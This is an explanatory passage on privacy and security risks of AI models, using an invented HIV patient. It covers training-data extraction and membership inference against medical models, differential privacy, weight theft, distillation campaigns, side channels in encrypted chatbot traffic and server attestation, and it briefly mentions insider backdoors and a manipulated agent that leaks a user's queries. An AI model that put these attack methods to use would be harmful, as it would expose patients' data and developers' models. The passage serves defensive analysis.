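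Some recovered facts are also partly guesswork. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning raised a model's recovery of people's email addresses from 27.0% to 77.7%, but recovery of arbitrary pairings stayed near 2%. A work address is easier to reconstruct because it often contains the person's name. Nothing in Anna's name suggests that she has HIV, so her diagnosis is more like an arbitrary pairing.

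Models trained on medical records can disclose diagnoses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals and found 3,192 pieces of legally protected health information in the output. They also read 200 outputs themselves and found other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships, in 98 of them.

Ronaghi and colleagues ran the test closest to Anna's case. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,000 notes about 26,948 family-medicine patients, with the names left in. They then imagined attackers who knew different amounts about a patient. An attacker who knew only what an acquaintance might, such as the patient's name, age, job and number of children, did no better than chance at recovering sensitive diagnoses.

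The result was very different when the attacker knew the patient's name, date of birth, doctor, practice and last visit date, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained text copied from the patient's notes. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain", but the outputs also revealed diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion (guessing would score 0.5).

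Ronaghi and colleagues matched patients in the training data with similar patients outside it to separate memorization from attribute inference. They chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so the study is closer to a worst case than to a typical case at an ordinary hospital. Still, a household member or billing clerk could easily have the details the attack needs.

### Whether a record was in the training data

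The strongest known tests of membership compare the target model with many others. To test for Anna's note, an attacker would train a set of reference models, some with her note and some without, and measure how well each predicts it. He would then see which group the target model resembles, using the ratio

Λ = Pr(the target's score, if the note was in training) ÷ Pr(the target's score, if it was not).

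A ratio well above 1 suggests that the note was in the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test membership inference on web text. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights. With ordinary training, in which the model sees each document once, the attack's AUROC never reached 0.7. Repetition again raised it. For one model, the AUROC was 0.620 after a single pass through the data, but 0.744 when the researchers trained the model twice on half the data.

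They also checked whether membership inference predicts extraction. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 really were, compared with the 500 or so expected by chance. But the model had at best about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reproducing one of those 713 when given its opening. To have a 90% chance of success, an attacker would need *n* attempts, where

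1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.9, so *n* ≈ 230,000.

A test that detects Anna's note may therefore say little about whether anyone could read it.

Few attackers could afford to train thousands of reference models, so these results suggest that membership inference is a modest threat to a single web page in a huge training set. Medical models may be more vulnerable. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* cites an AUROC of 0.90 for models trained on medical notes. A hospital has far less text than the web and may train on it several times, which would make the attack easier.

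### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy sets on one record's influence has an exact definition. Let *D* be the hospital's dataset and *D*′ the same dataset without Anna's note. Let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let *S* be any set of models it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

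Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any outcome can become because of Anna's note. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and it should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. If both are zero, her note has no effect, and the model can learn nothing from anyone's note.

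For membership inference, the limit has a simple meaning. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's note was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the finished model can raise his confidence to at most

*e*^ε ÷ (1 + *e*^ε),

which is 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 88% if ε is 2 and 99.97% if ε is 8. Real attacks usually do much worse than this limit allows, but at ε = 8 the guarantee itself promises very little. It also doesn't stop the model from learning from other patients which medicines treat HIV.

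Developers usually meet the definition by changing how training updates the weights. An ordinary update uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Differentially private gradient descent works as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient, *g*, for each one.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by multiplying *g* by the smaller of 1 and *C* ÷ ‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length.
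3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights and adds the step's privacy loss to a running account.

If *C* is 1 and Anna's unusual note has a gradient of length 5, the program shrinks the gradient to a fifth of its length. A routine note's gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. Clipping limits how much any one note can change the weights, so a fixed amount of noise can hide whether a particular note was in the training data.

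The account is necessary because every step reveals a little more. The simplest method adds up the losses, so 100 steps with ε = 0.1 each give a total of at most ε = 10. Better methods give a smaller total, partly because Anna's note is absent from most of the random batches. Large batches also help, because the program adds the noise once per batch and divides it among more records.

### What VaultGemma gave up for privacy

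Google used this method for an entire pretraining run, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). The model has 1 billion weights, and training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences per batch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 with the original. It detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

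The cost in accuracy was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

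The guarantee also protects only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person, and it counts repeated sequences separately. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times. If Anna's diagnosis appeared in seven sequences, the standard rule for groups of records would give ε = 14 for all of them together, with a larger δ. Since *e*¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, that guarantee would be very weak. A hospital would do better to limit each patient's total contribution, although this needs more noise.

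Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of the claims was correct. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2, which came out before any of the reference articles existed. VaultGemma made false statements about what it hadn't learned instead of leaving it out. They suggest that the noise spreads probability from the right token to wrong ones.

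Differential privacy lowered performance less when it was applied during fine-tuning. GPT-J fine-tuned on new articles scored 56.1% on science topics without privacy and 53.5% at ε = 8. On articles about recent AI products, which its earlier training data could not have covered, the score fell from 37.7% to 31.6%, slightly below the score before any fine-tuning. In another test with invented facts, no model trained at ε = 13 or lower learned a fact even after 900 repetitions. That test used only 30 facts, and private training works much better with large datasets, but a hospital's dataset may well be relatively small.

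### Removing records or restricting access

Villa and colleagues argue that hiding training data from a model's own users conflicts with making the model useful. They recommend either removing private data before training or giving access to the model only to people who are allowed to see that data.

Removal works no matter who queries the model or copies its weights, but without Anna's HIV diagnosis, the model can't learn from her case how HIV affects chest pain. The hospital could instead remove her name and keep the diagnosis. However, *Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that records without names can still contain device numbers, medicines and other details that identify a patient when combined with outside data. Filters also miss some names. A filter that cleaned 99% of the notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' study would leave names in nearly 3,800 of them.

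The hospital has to do this before training. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content that models memorised in an earlier stage remained after further fine-tuning.

Restricting access lets the hospital keep useful details in the training data, but the model must then be limited to people who are allowed to read every patient's record. Many hospitals don't give any nurse or clerk that much access. A billing clerk who can't open Anna's chart could type the details from her appointment reminder into the model to try to extract what the chart says. Restricting access also doesn't protect the data if someone steals the weights.

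Differential privacy is most useful for records that a hospital didn't know it had to remove. It adds little protection if the same diagnosis appears in dozens of notes and the guarantee covers only one of them.

### When leakage is the main danger

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a small model on its complete patient files to draft discharge letters, and then lets neighbouring clinics use it. The data is secret, much of it repeats, and the model writes free text for people who have no right to see most of the records. Leakage is probably a bigger risk than corruption for this model, because a doctor reads and signs each letter and has a chance to correct a bad draft, but the hospital can't take back Anna's diagnosis once a clinic's receptionist has read it.

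If the triage assistant shows nurses only a rating from 1 to 5, an outsider might still use the ratings for membership inference but can't get the model to output a note from its training data. A wrong rating, however, could kill a patient. For a general model trained on web pages, much of the text that might leak is already public, while its errors can affect everyone who uses it.

Ronaghi and colleagues have published the code for their test, so before giving any clinic access to its letter-writing model, the hospital could use details from its own appointment reminders to check how much the model would disclose.

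## Stolen weights and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities and any training data it has memorised, and avoids most of the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they may be able to infer from the weights. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the $78 million estimated for training GPT-4 would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens of output.

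The thief can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and he can study it for as long as he likes. Because the model runs on his own computers, the developer can't see what he does with it or cut off his access, as it could with a suspicious customer.

Weight theft is the strongest reason for the companies with the most capable models to put confidentiality first, because they can't recall a stolen file. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time.

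A thief can keep stolen weights indefinitely, but the lead they provide shrinks as matching the model takes less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, matching a $200 million model four years later would take a sixty-fourth of the computing power, which would cost about $3 million at the same prices.

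Theft is also less useful to a rival that has almost caught up. The security researcher Lisa Thiergart argued in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, that sabotage then becomes more tempting. If two countries have equally good models and both use them to speed up AI research, the one that is sabotaged may never make up the lost weeks or months. So even for a leading company, the case for confidentiality depends partly on how far ahead it is.

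The case is much weaker for the hospital. If it built its triage assistant on an open-weight model, a thief could have downloaded most of the capability for free. The hospital needs to protect the weights mainly because they may have memorised patients' notes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many involve no hacking. An attacker can bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired or break in with weapons. Others need little money. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

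RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs at the bottom, through criminal gangs and insiders in the middle, to top-priority operations by the most capable states. For each class, the experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to bring the attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company. Each security level is the protection needed against one class. Level 3, for example, must cover every attack that scored above 1 for gangs and insiders.

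These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. RAND suspects that it has underestimated states, because most of their attacks never become public. Each score is also for a single attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The framework covers only theft, copying and imitation. RAND acknowledged that integrity matters but left it out, along with attacks such as data poisoning.

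### A draft standard for level 5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for the highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

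Under the draft, a company keeps its weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed software may run there, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The chips must also provide attestation, a hardware-backed proof of which software they are running.

If all of this fails, a hardware limit on outgoing data still makes the weights slow to copy:

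time to copy = file size ÷ permitted rate.

In a hypothetical example, stealing a 2-terabyte file at 10 kilobytes a second would take more than six years, even if nobody noticed. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need about 19 months.

At four bytes per token, the same limit would let out about 2,500 tokens of text a second. That is enough for a research team, so it suits the draft's main use case, a company that uses its best model to automate its own AI research. A company selling access to the model to millions of customers would need a much higher limit, which would protect the weights less.

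Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also say that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker.

### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

A limit on outgoing data does little to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Thiergart notes that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. At 10 kilobytes a second, two kilobytes of code would take a fifth of a second to send, and an engineer could also memorize it.

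The loss could still be large. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a rival with two years of a leading company's insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights and define five levels of protection to match RAND's levels for weights. Their main recommendation is to compartmentalise information so that few people know the whole of an important method. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit employees, who may reveal secrets in casual conversation or at conferences.

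The lower levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with work more than the equivalent protections for weights, because a company can secure a file without restricting the people who discuss it.

### What companies promise and how secure they are

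AI companies' public commitments are better evidence of their intentions than of their actual security. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, set safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. RAND designed its security levels partly so that outsiders could judge what a company's security measures achieve in practice.

In May 2025, Thiergart said that companies didn't publicly state which level they had reached. She informally estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and others much further behind. Some still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, so she deals with these companies directly but also has a reason to stress how much work remains. The companies may have improved since.

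Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial AI chips still fell short of the draft standard's requirements for level 5. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depended on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers didn't claim to protect against physical attacks. A company that relied on these chips alone could not have met the requirements, regardless of its policy.

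### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), this requires only standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of the original model's architecture. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

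RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, but distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. The copier still has to pay for training, and the new model only approximates the skills the copier queried. The developer may also notice the queries and cut off access.

Hiding part of the model's output may not help much. Some interfaces reveal scores for only the *K* likeliest tokens at each step. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. If the model has *V* possible tokens and no hidden one scores above τ, the hidden tokens' share of the probability is at most

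*U* = (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ ÷ (*Z* + (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ),

where *Z* is the sum of *e*^score over the visible tokens. With 100,000 possible tokens, 20 of them visible, τ = 0 and *Z* = 1 million, the hidden share is at most about 9%.

Nie and colleagues then tried to copy the mathematical skill of a Qwen3 model. Training on the visible scores recovered 12% of what they call its private capability, training on all the scores recovered 56%, and training on text the model had generated recovered 96%. This was a single experiment in mathematics, but it suggests that hiding scores offers little protection if anyone can buy the model's full answers.

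### Anthropic's accusations and the dispute over Kimi K3

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
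| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other answers |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them, but Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses for use in reinforcement learning. Either kind of exchange could be worth more than an ordinary answer.

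Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it used the post to argue for the US export controls on chips that it has long supported. CNN asked all three for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes no reply.

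In July the argument turned to Kimi K3, a strong new model from Moonshot. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, senior Trump administration officials described distillation as "stealing". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claims lacked evidence and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Transformer, which supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, conceded that nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

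The NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said Moonshot had trained K3 on significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They listed the models and skills involved but didn't measure how much any of them contributed.

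The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

Two days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers several kinds of misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that it attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Dividing the figures for three campaigns by the number of accounts gives very different rates:

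| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 prompts a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, is easy to tell from a person, while an account that sends six looks normal. Moonshot's prompts were also real questions from its own customers. It secretly passed these to Claude and presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their questions were going.

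None of this shows how much Claude's answers contributed to K3. To find out, someone would have to train K3 again without them and compare the results, and only Moonshot could do that.

### Which protections also prevent tampering

Several measures in the SL5 draft protect against both theft and tampering, but some work against only one of them:

| Measure | Prevents theft | Prevents tampering |
|---|---|---|
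| Two people approve operations on the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Only tested, signed software runs near the weights | Yes | Yes |
| The network has no outside connections | Yes | Partly, because poisoned data can arrive by approved routes |
| Hardware limits outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Shielding blocks stray radio signals from equipment | Yes | No |
| Staff isolate and screen incoming data | Partly | Yes, if the screening works |

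Access control helps against both theft and sabotage, because copying a file and editing it both require access. Limiting outgoing data helps only against theft, which requires moving terabytes out. A saboteur may not need to move any data out. For example, an insider could plant a backdoor by changing a small fraction of the weights in place.

Access control prevents tampering only if it covers the training code and data as well as the weights. RAND considers weights relatively easy to protect because most jobs don't require reading the whole file. But many engineers need to change the training code and data to do their jobs, so a company can't lock them out. It has to check their changes, which is harder than stopping someone from copying a file.

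One defence against distillation is to deliberately make the model's answers worse. The US agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also suggest limiting the depth of the model's reasoning or switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them. If a company with 10 million customers wrongly suspected one in a thousand, 10,000 would get worse answers without knowing why.

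## Exposed user queries

People can also reveal private information to a model by using it, even if its training data contains nothing about them. Suppose Anna Weiss, the invented patient with HIV, gets chest pain again at home. She types into a chatbot: "I'm HIV-positive and started new tablets last week. Now my chest hurts when I breathe in. Is it the tablets? I'm flying to Oslo with my manager on Thursday and he doesn't know."

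The user's phone encrypts the message and sends it over Wi-Fi and the internet to the provider. The provider's servers decrypt it because an ordinary model can only work on readable text. Encryption therefore protects the message in transit, but not from whoever controls the servers.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can unlock her phone | The whole conversation, if the app keeps a history |
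| Her Wi-Fi operator and internet company | Which service she uses, when, and the size and timing of the encrypted packets |
| The provider's staff | The full text, if their jobs give them access to the servers or logs |
| Contractors who review conversations | The conversations the provider sends them, perhaps without her name |
| Courts and opposing lawyers | Whatever the provider still holds and a judge orders it to produce |
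| Other users | Nothing, unless she shares the conversation or a fault displays it to them |
| Future models | The text, if the provider trains on it, and a later user might then extract it |

Users may not know everyone who can read their queries. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a chatbot is an agent with access to a user's email, an attacker who manipulates it may also get it to send the user's queries elsewhere.

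### Why a conversation reveals more than a search

If Anna had typed "HIV tablets chest pain" into a search engine, the query would have suggested a diagnosis, though she could have been searching for a friend. In her message to the chatbot, she states the diagnosis as her own, says whom she is hiding it from and gives her travel plans. If the chatbot asks what else she takes and whether she has told her doctor, her answers will reveal more.

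OpenAI has made a similar argument in court. *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that the company likened a complete conversation to overhearing a whole private discussion, and a single question and answer to hearing a five-second clip.

Searches can identify people too. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of the users from her searches. They needed many of them, but a colleague of Anna's might recognise her from this one message, even without her name.

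### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The *Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors have brought similar cases, and they want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the model uses their work. Most people whose conversations are in those logs are not involved in the dispute.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that users had shared sensitive details, such as financial information and intimate discussions of wedding vows, in conversations they expected to disappear (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*). According to Lightcap's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most software that businesses had built on OpenAI's models.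 It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers whose contracts kept their queries out of the logs.

The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it would still store some user data from April to September, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

The two sides also disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news publishers later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

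Wang rejected this in November. She reasoned that even unrelated conversations bear on OpenAI's claim of fair use because they help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected them enough. He also distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls, since users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The company says it has complied.

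OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as 20 million random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants could see. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample excludes temporary and deleted chats, and that nobody outside the process knows how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal details. An OpenAI witness estimated that the removal would take one engineer a fifth of their time for three to four weeks. That is only three or four working days, so software must have done nearly all of it. If the software left an identifying detail in one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 conversations could still identify someone.

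Removing too much from conversations is also a problem, because the details that identify people are often what make a conversation worth reading. In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that Wang called it "unusable".

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predate a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The parties were to discuss safeguards for users in a confidential conference, and it isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI has handed the logs over.

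The sanctions motion accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some in breach of Wang's order to keep them. It also alleges OpenAI could search its logs all along while telling the court that it couldn't. If it could, some of the dispute about handing over strangers' conversations may have been avoidable, though Wang considered even unrelated conversations relevant.

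OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In the last reported step, on 14 August, it asked the judge to reject the sanctions (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle without a trial the main question of whether the copying was fair use.

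A provider's promise to delete conversations depends on the courts, and deleting a conversation to protect a user can look to someone else like destroying evidence. None of this shows that a chat in the sample has reached the public. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

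### Shared chats in search results

Users have also published conversations without meaning to. ChatGPT lets users create links to their conversations, and in 2025 the page for doing so included an option to make the chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. In July of that year the magazine *Fast Company* found about 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health and other intimate subjects. OpenAI removed the option within days, but the news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

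The following month *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a share button, and xAI hadn't warned them that search engines could find the shared conversations.

ChatGPT's users had at least ticked a box, so OpenAI could argue that they authorised the disclosure. That argument is weak if the users thought they were sending a link to one person. Deleting a link doesn't help much once somebody has copied the page.

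### Guessing the subject from encrypted traffic

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without decrypting it. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so that the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words in each packet but not the packet's size, which is roughly

size of packet = size of text + a fixed overhead.

When a model streams its answer word by word, a long word makes a bigger packet than a short one, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced each word. An answer about HIV drugs may therefore have a different pattern of packet sizes and timings from an answer about holiday plans.

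In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the size and timing of encrypted packets reveal about a user's query. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent them to 28 commercial models along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the sensitive topic from the recorded packet sizes and timings alone.

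For many of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of sensitive conversations it finds. The researchers also considered an observer who watches 10,000 conversations, only one of which is about the sensitive topic. Wrongly flagging 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms, but the researchers estimated that for many models the observer could catch 5% to 50% of the sensitive conversations without raising any false alarms.

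The study covered a single topic, and the researchers trained their classifiers on traffic from the same models they attacked. It doesn't show that someone could reconstruct Anna's question, or that anyone has used the method on real people. But a government could use the method to choose which users to investigate further.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, so that its size reveals less about the words. Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft says that with its own fix, the attack is no longer a practical risk. Providers can also group several tokens into each packet or insert fake packets, but in the researchers' tests none of these measures removed the leak completely. Anna could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes it harder for a café's Wi-Fi to tell which traffic belongs to the chatbot, though the VPN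 company can then watch the traffic.

### Deleting, opting out and running a model at home

A retention limit reduces how much a break-in or a court order can expose. If Anna asks one question a day for three years, a provider that keeps everything has about 1,100 of them, while one that deletes each after 30 days has only the latest 30, which can still be exposed. OpenAI says it removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. In 2025, the legal exception applied to most ChatGPT users for more than four months.

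Opting out of training only prevents a future model from memorising a user's question. The provider may still log the question, let staff read it and produce it in court. Business customers with a zero-retention contract get more protection, as OpenAI says it never logs their prompts or answers. Even then, the servers have to process each prompt in readable form to answer it, and the customer can't check from outside that no copy has been kept.

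A local model runs on the user's own device, so the question doesn't have to reach a provider. Anna could download an open-weight model and ask it about her tablets with the internet switched off. There would be no provider's log for a court to demand and no traffic for a network operator to analyse. But a model that fits on a phone is usually less capable than the best models in a data centre, so its advice about chest pain may be worse. A local model still sends information out if it searches the web.

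Someone who steals the unlocked phone can still read the chat. A local model is private only if the downloaded software is genuine. The fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, for example, stole data from its users' computers. A hospital can avoid some of these limits by running a larger model on its own servers, but its staff then take the provider's place in the table.

### Checking the server before sending the question

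Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the owner of the computer that processes it. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted or otherwise isolated, so an administrator can't read it directly. In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service of this kind for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own models. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models.

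Anna's phone still needs some way to know that it is talking to a protected server and not an ordinary one that makes the same promise. Attestation provides this evidence. The details vary between systems, but in outline it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the server's chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software before it runs. It combines the hashes into a single measurement, *m*, by the rule new *m* = hash(old *m*, hash of the next piece). A change to any piece changes the final measurement.
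3. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the public key and something that shows the statement is recent.
4. The phone uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, then looks for the measurement in a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts Anna's question with the server's public key. Only a server with the private key can decrypt it.
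6. The server runs the model, encrypts the answer and deletes the question.

The last step is a promise about what the software does, but attestation only identifies the software. If an Apple employee adds a line that saves every question to a file, the software's measurement changes. The phone doesn't find the new measurement in the list, so it refuses to send anything. But if Apple approves the altered software and adds its measurement to the list, the phone accepts it. The secrecy of Anna's question therefore depends on the integrity of both the server's software and Apple's process for approving it.

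Apple makes the list public and impossible to alter unnoticed, and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. This would make a secret version for one user hard to hide. But researchers have to actually inspect the software, and code with an honest mistake can still pass the check. Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily pick out a particular user's questions.

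Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system. NCC found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal which user had sent a request under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

Attestation also relies on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server connects a device costing under $1,000 to the server's memory. The researchers used it to extract secrets from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass the phone's checks. The researchers didn't demonstrate this on Apple's chips, but the attack is a reason to care who has physical access to the servers.

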